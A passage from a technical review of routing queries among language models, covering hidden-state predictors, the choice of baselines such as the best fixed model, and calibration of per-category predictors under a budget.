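| Nearest queries by a language model's hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

The hidden state was also more accurate at predicting which of two models would have the higher utility on a query, so its gain probably reflects better comparisons between models. For routing, this is much stronger evidence than a high AUROC pooled over models.

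The choice of baseline matters as much for a router as for a success predictor. *SCX Router* (2026) points out that a router that beats the average of the candidate models has only improved on choosing one at random. Its router scored 0.707, against 0.696 for the best fixed model, which has a slight advantage because the researchers chose it using the same test results. They conclude that routing helps most when the candidates' outcomes differ and the query gives some indication of which will succeed.

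A router with a limited budget also has to compare queries with each other, because paying for a stronger model on one query leaves less money for the rest. It needs to rank queries by how much the stronger model would raise the chance of success, so these estimates must be comparable across tasks. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) tested routing on unfamiliar categories by fitting eight separate predictors and applying one threshold to all their scores. The predictors weren't calibrated relative to each other, so the same threshold could send too many queries to the stronger model in one category and too few in another.
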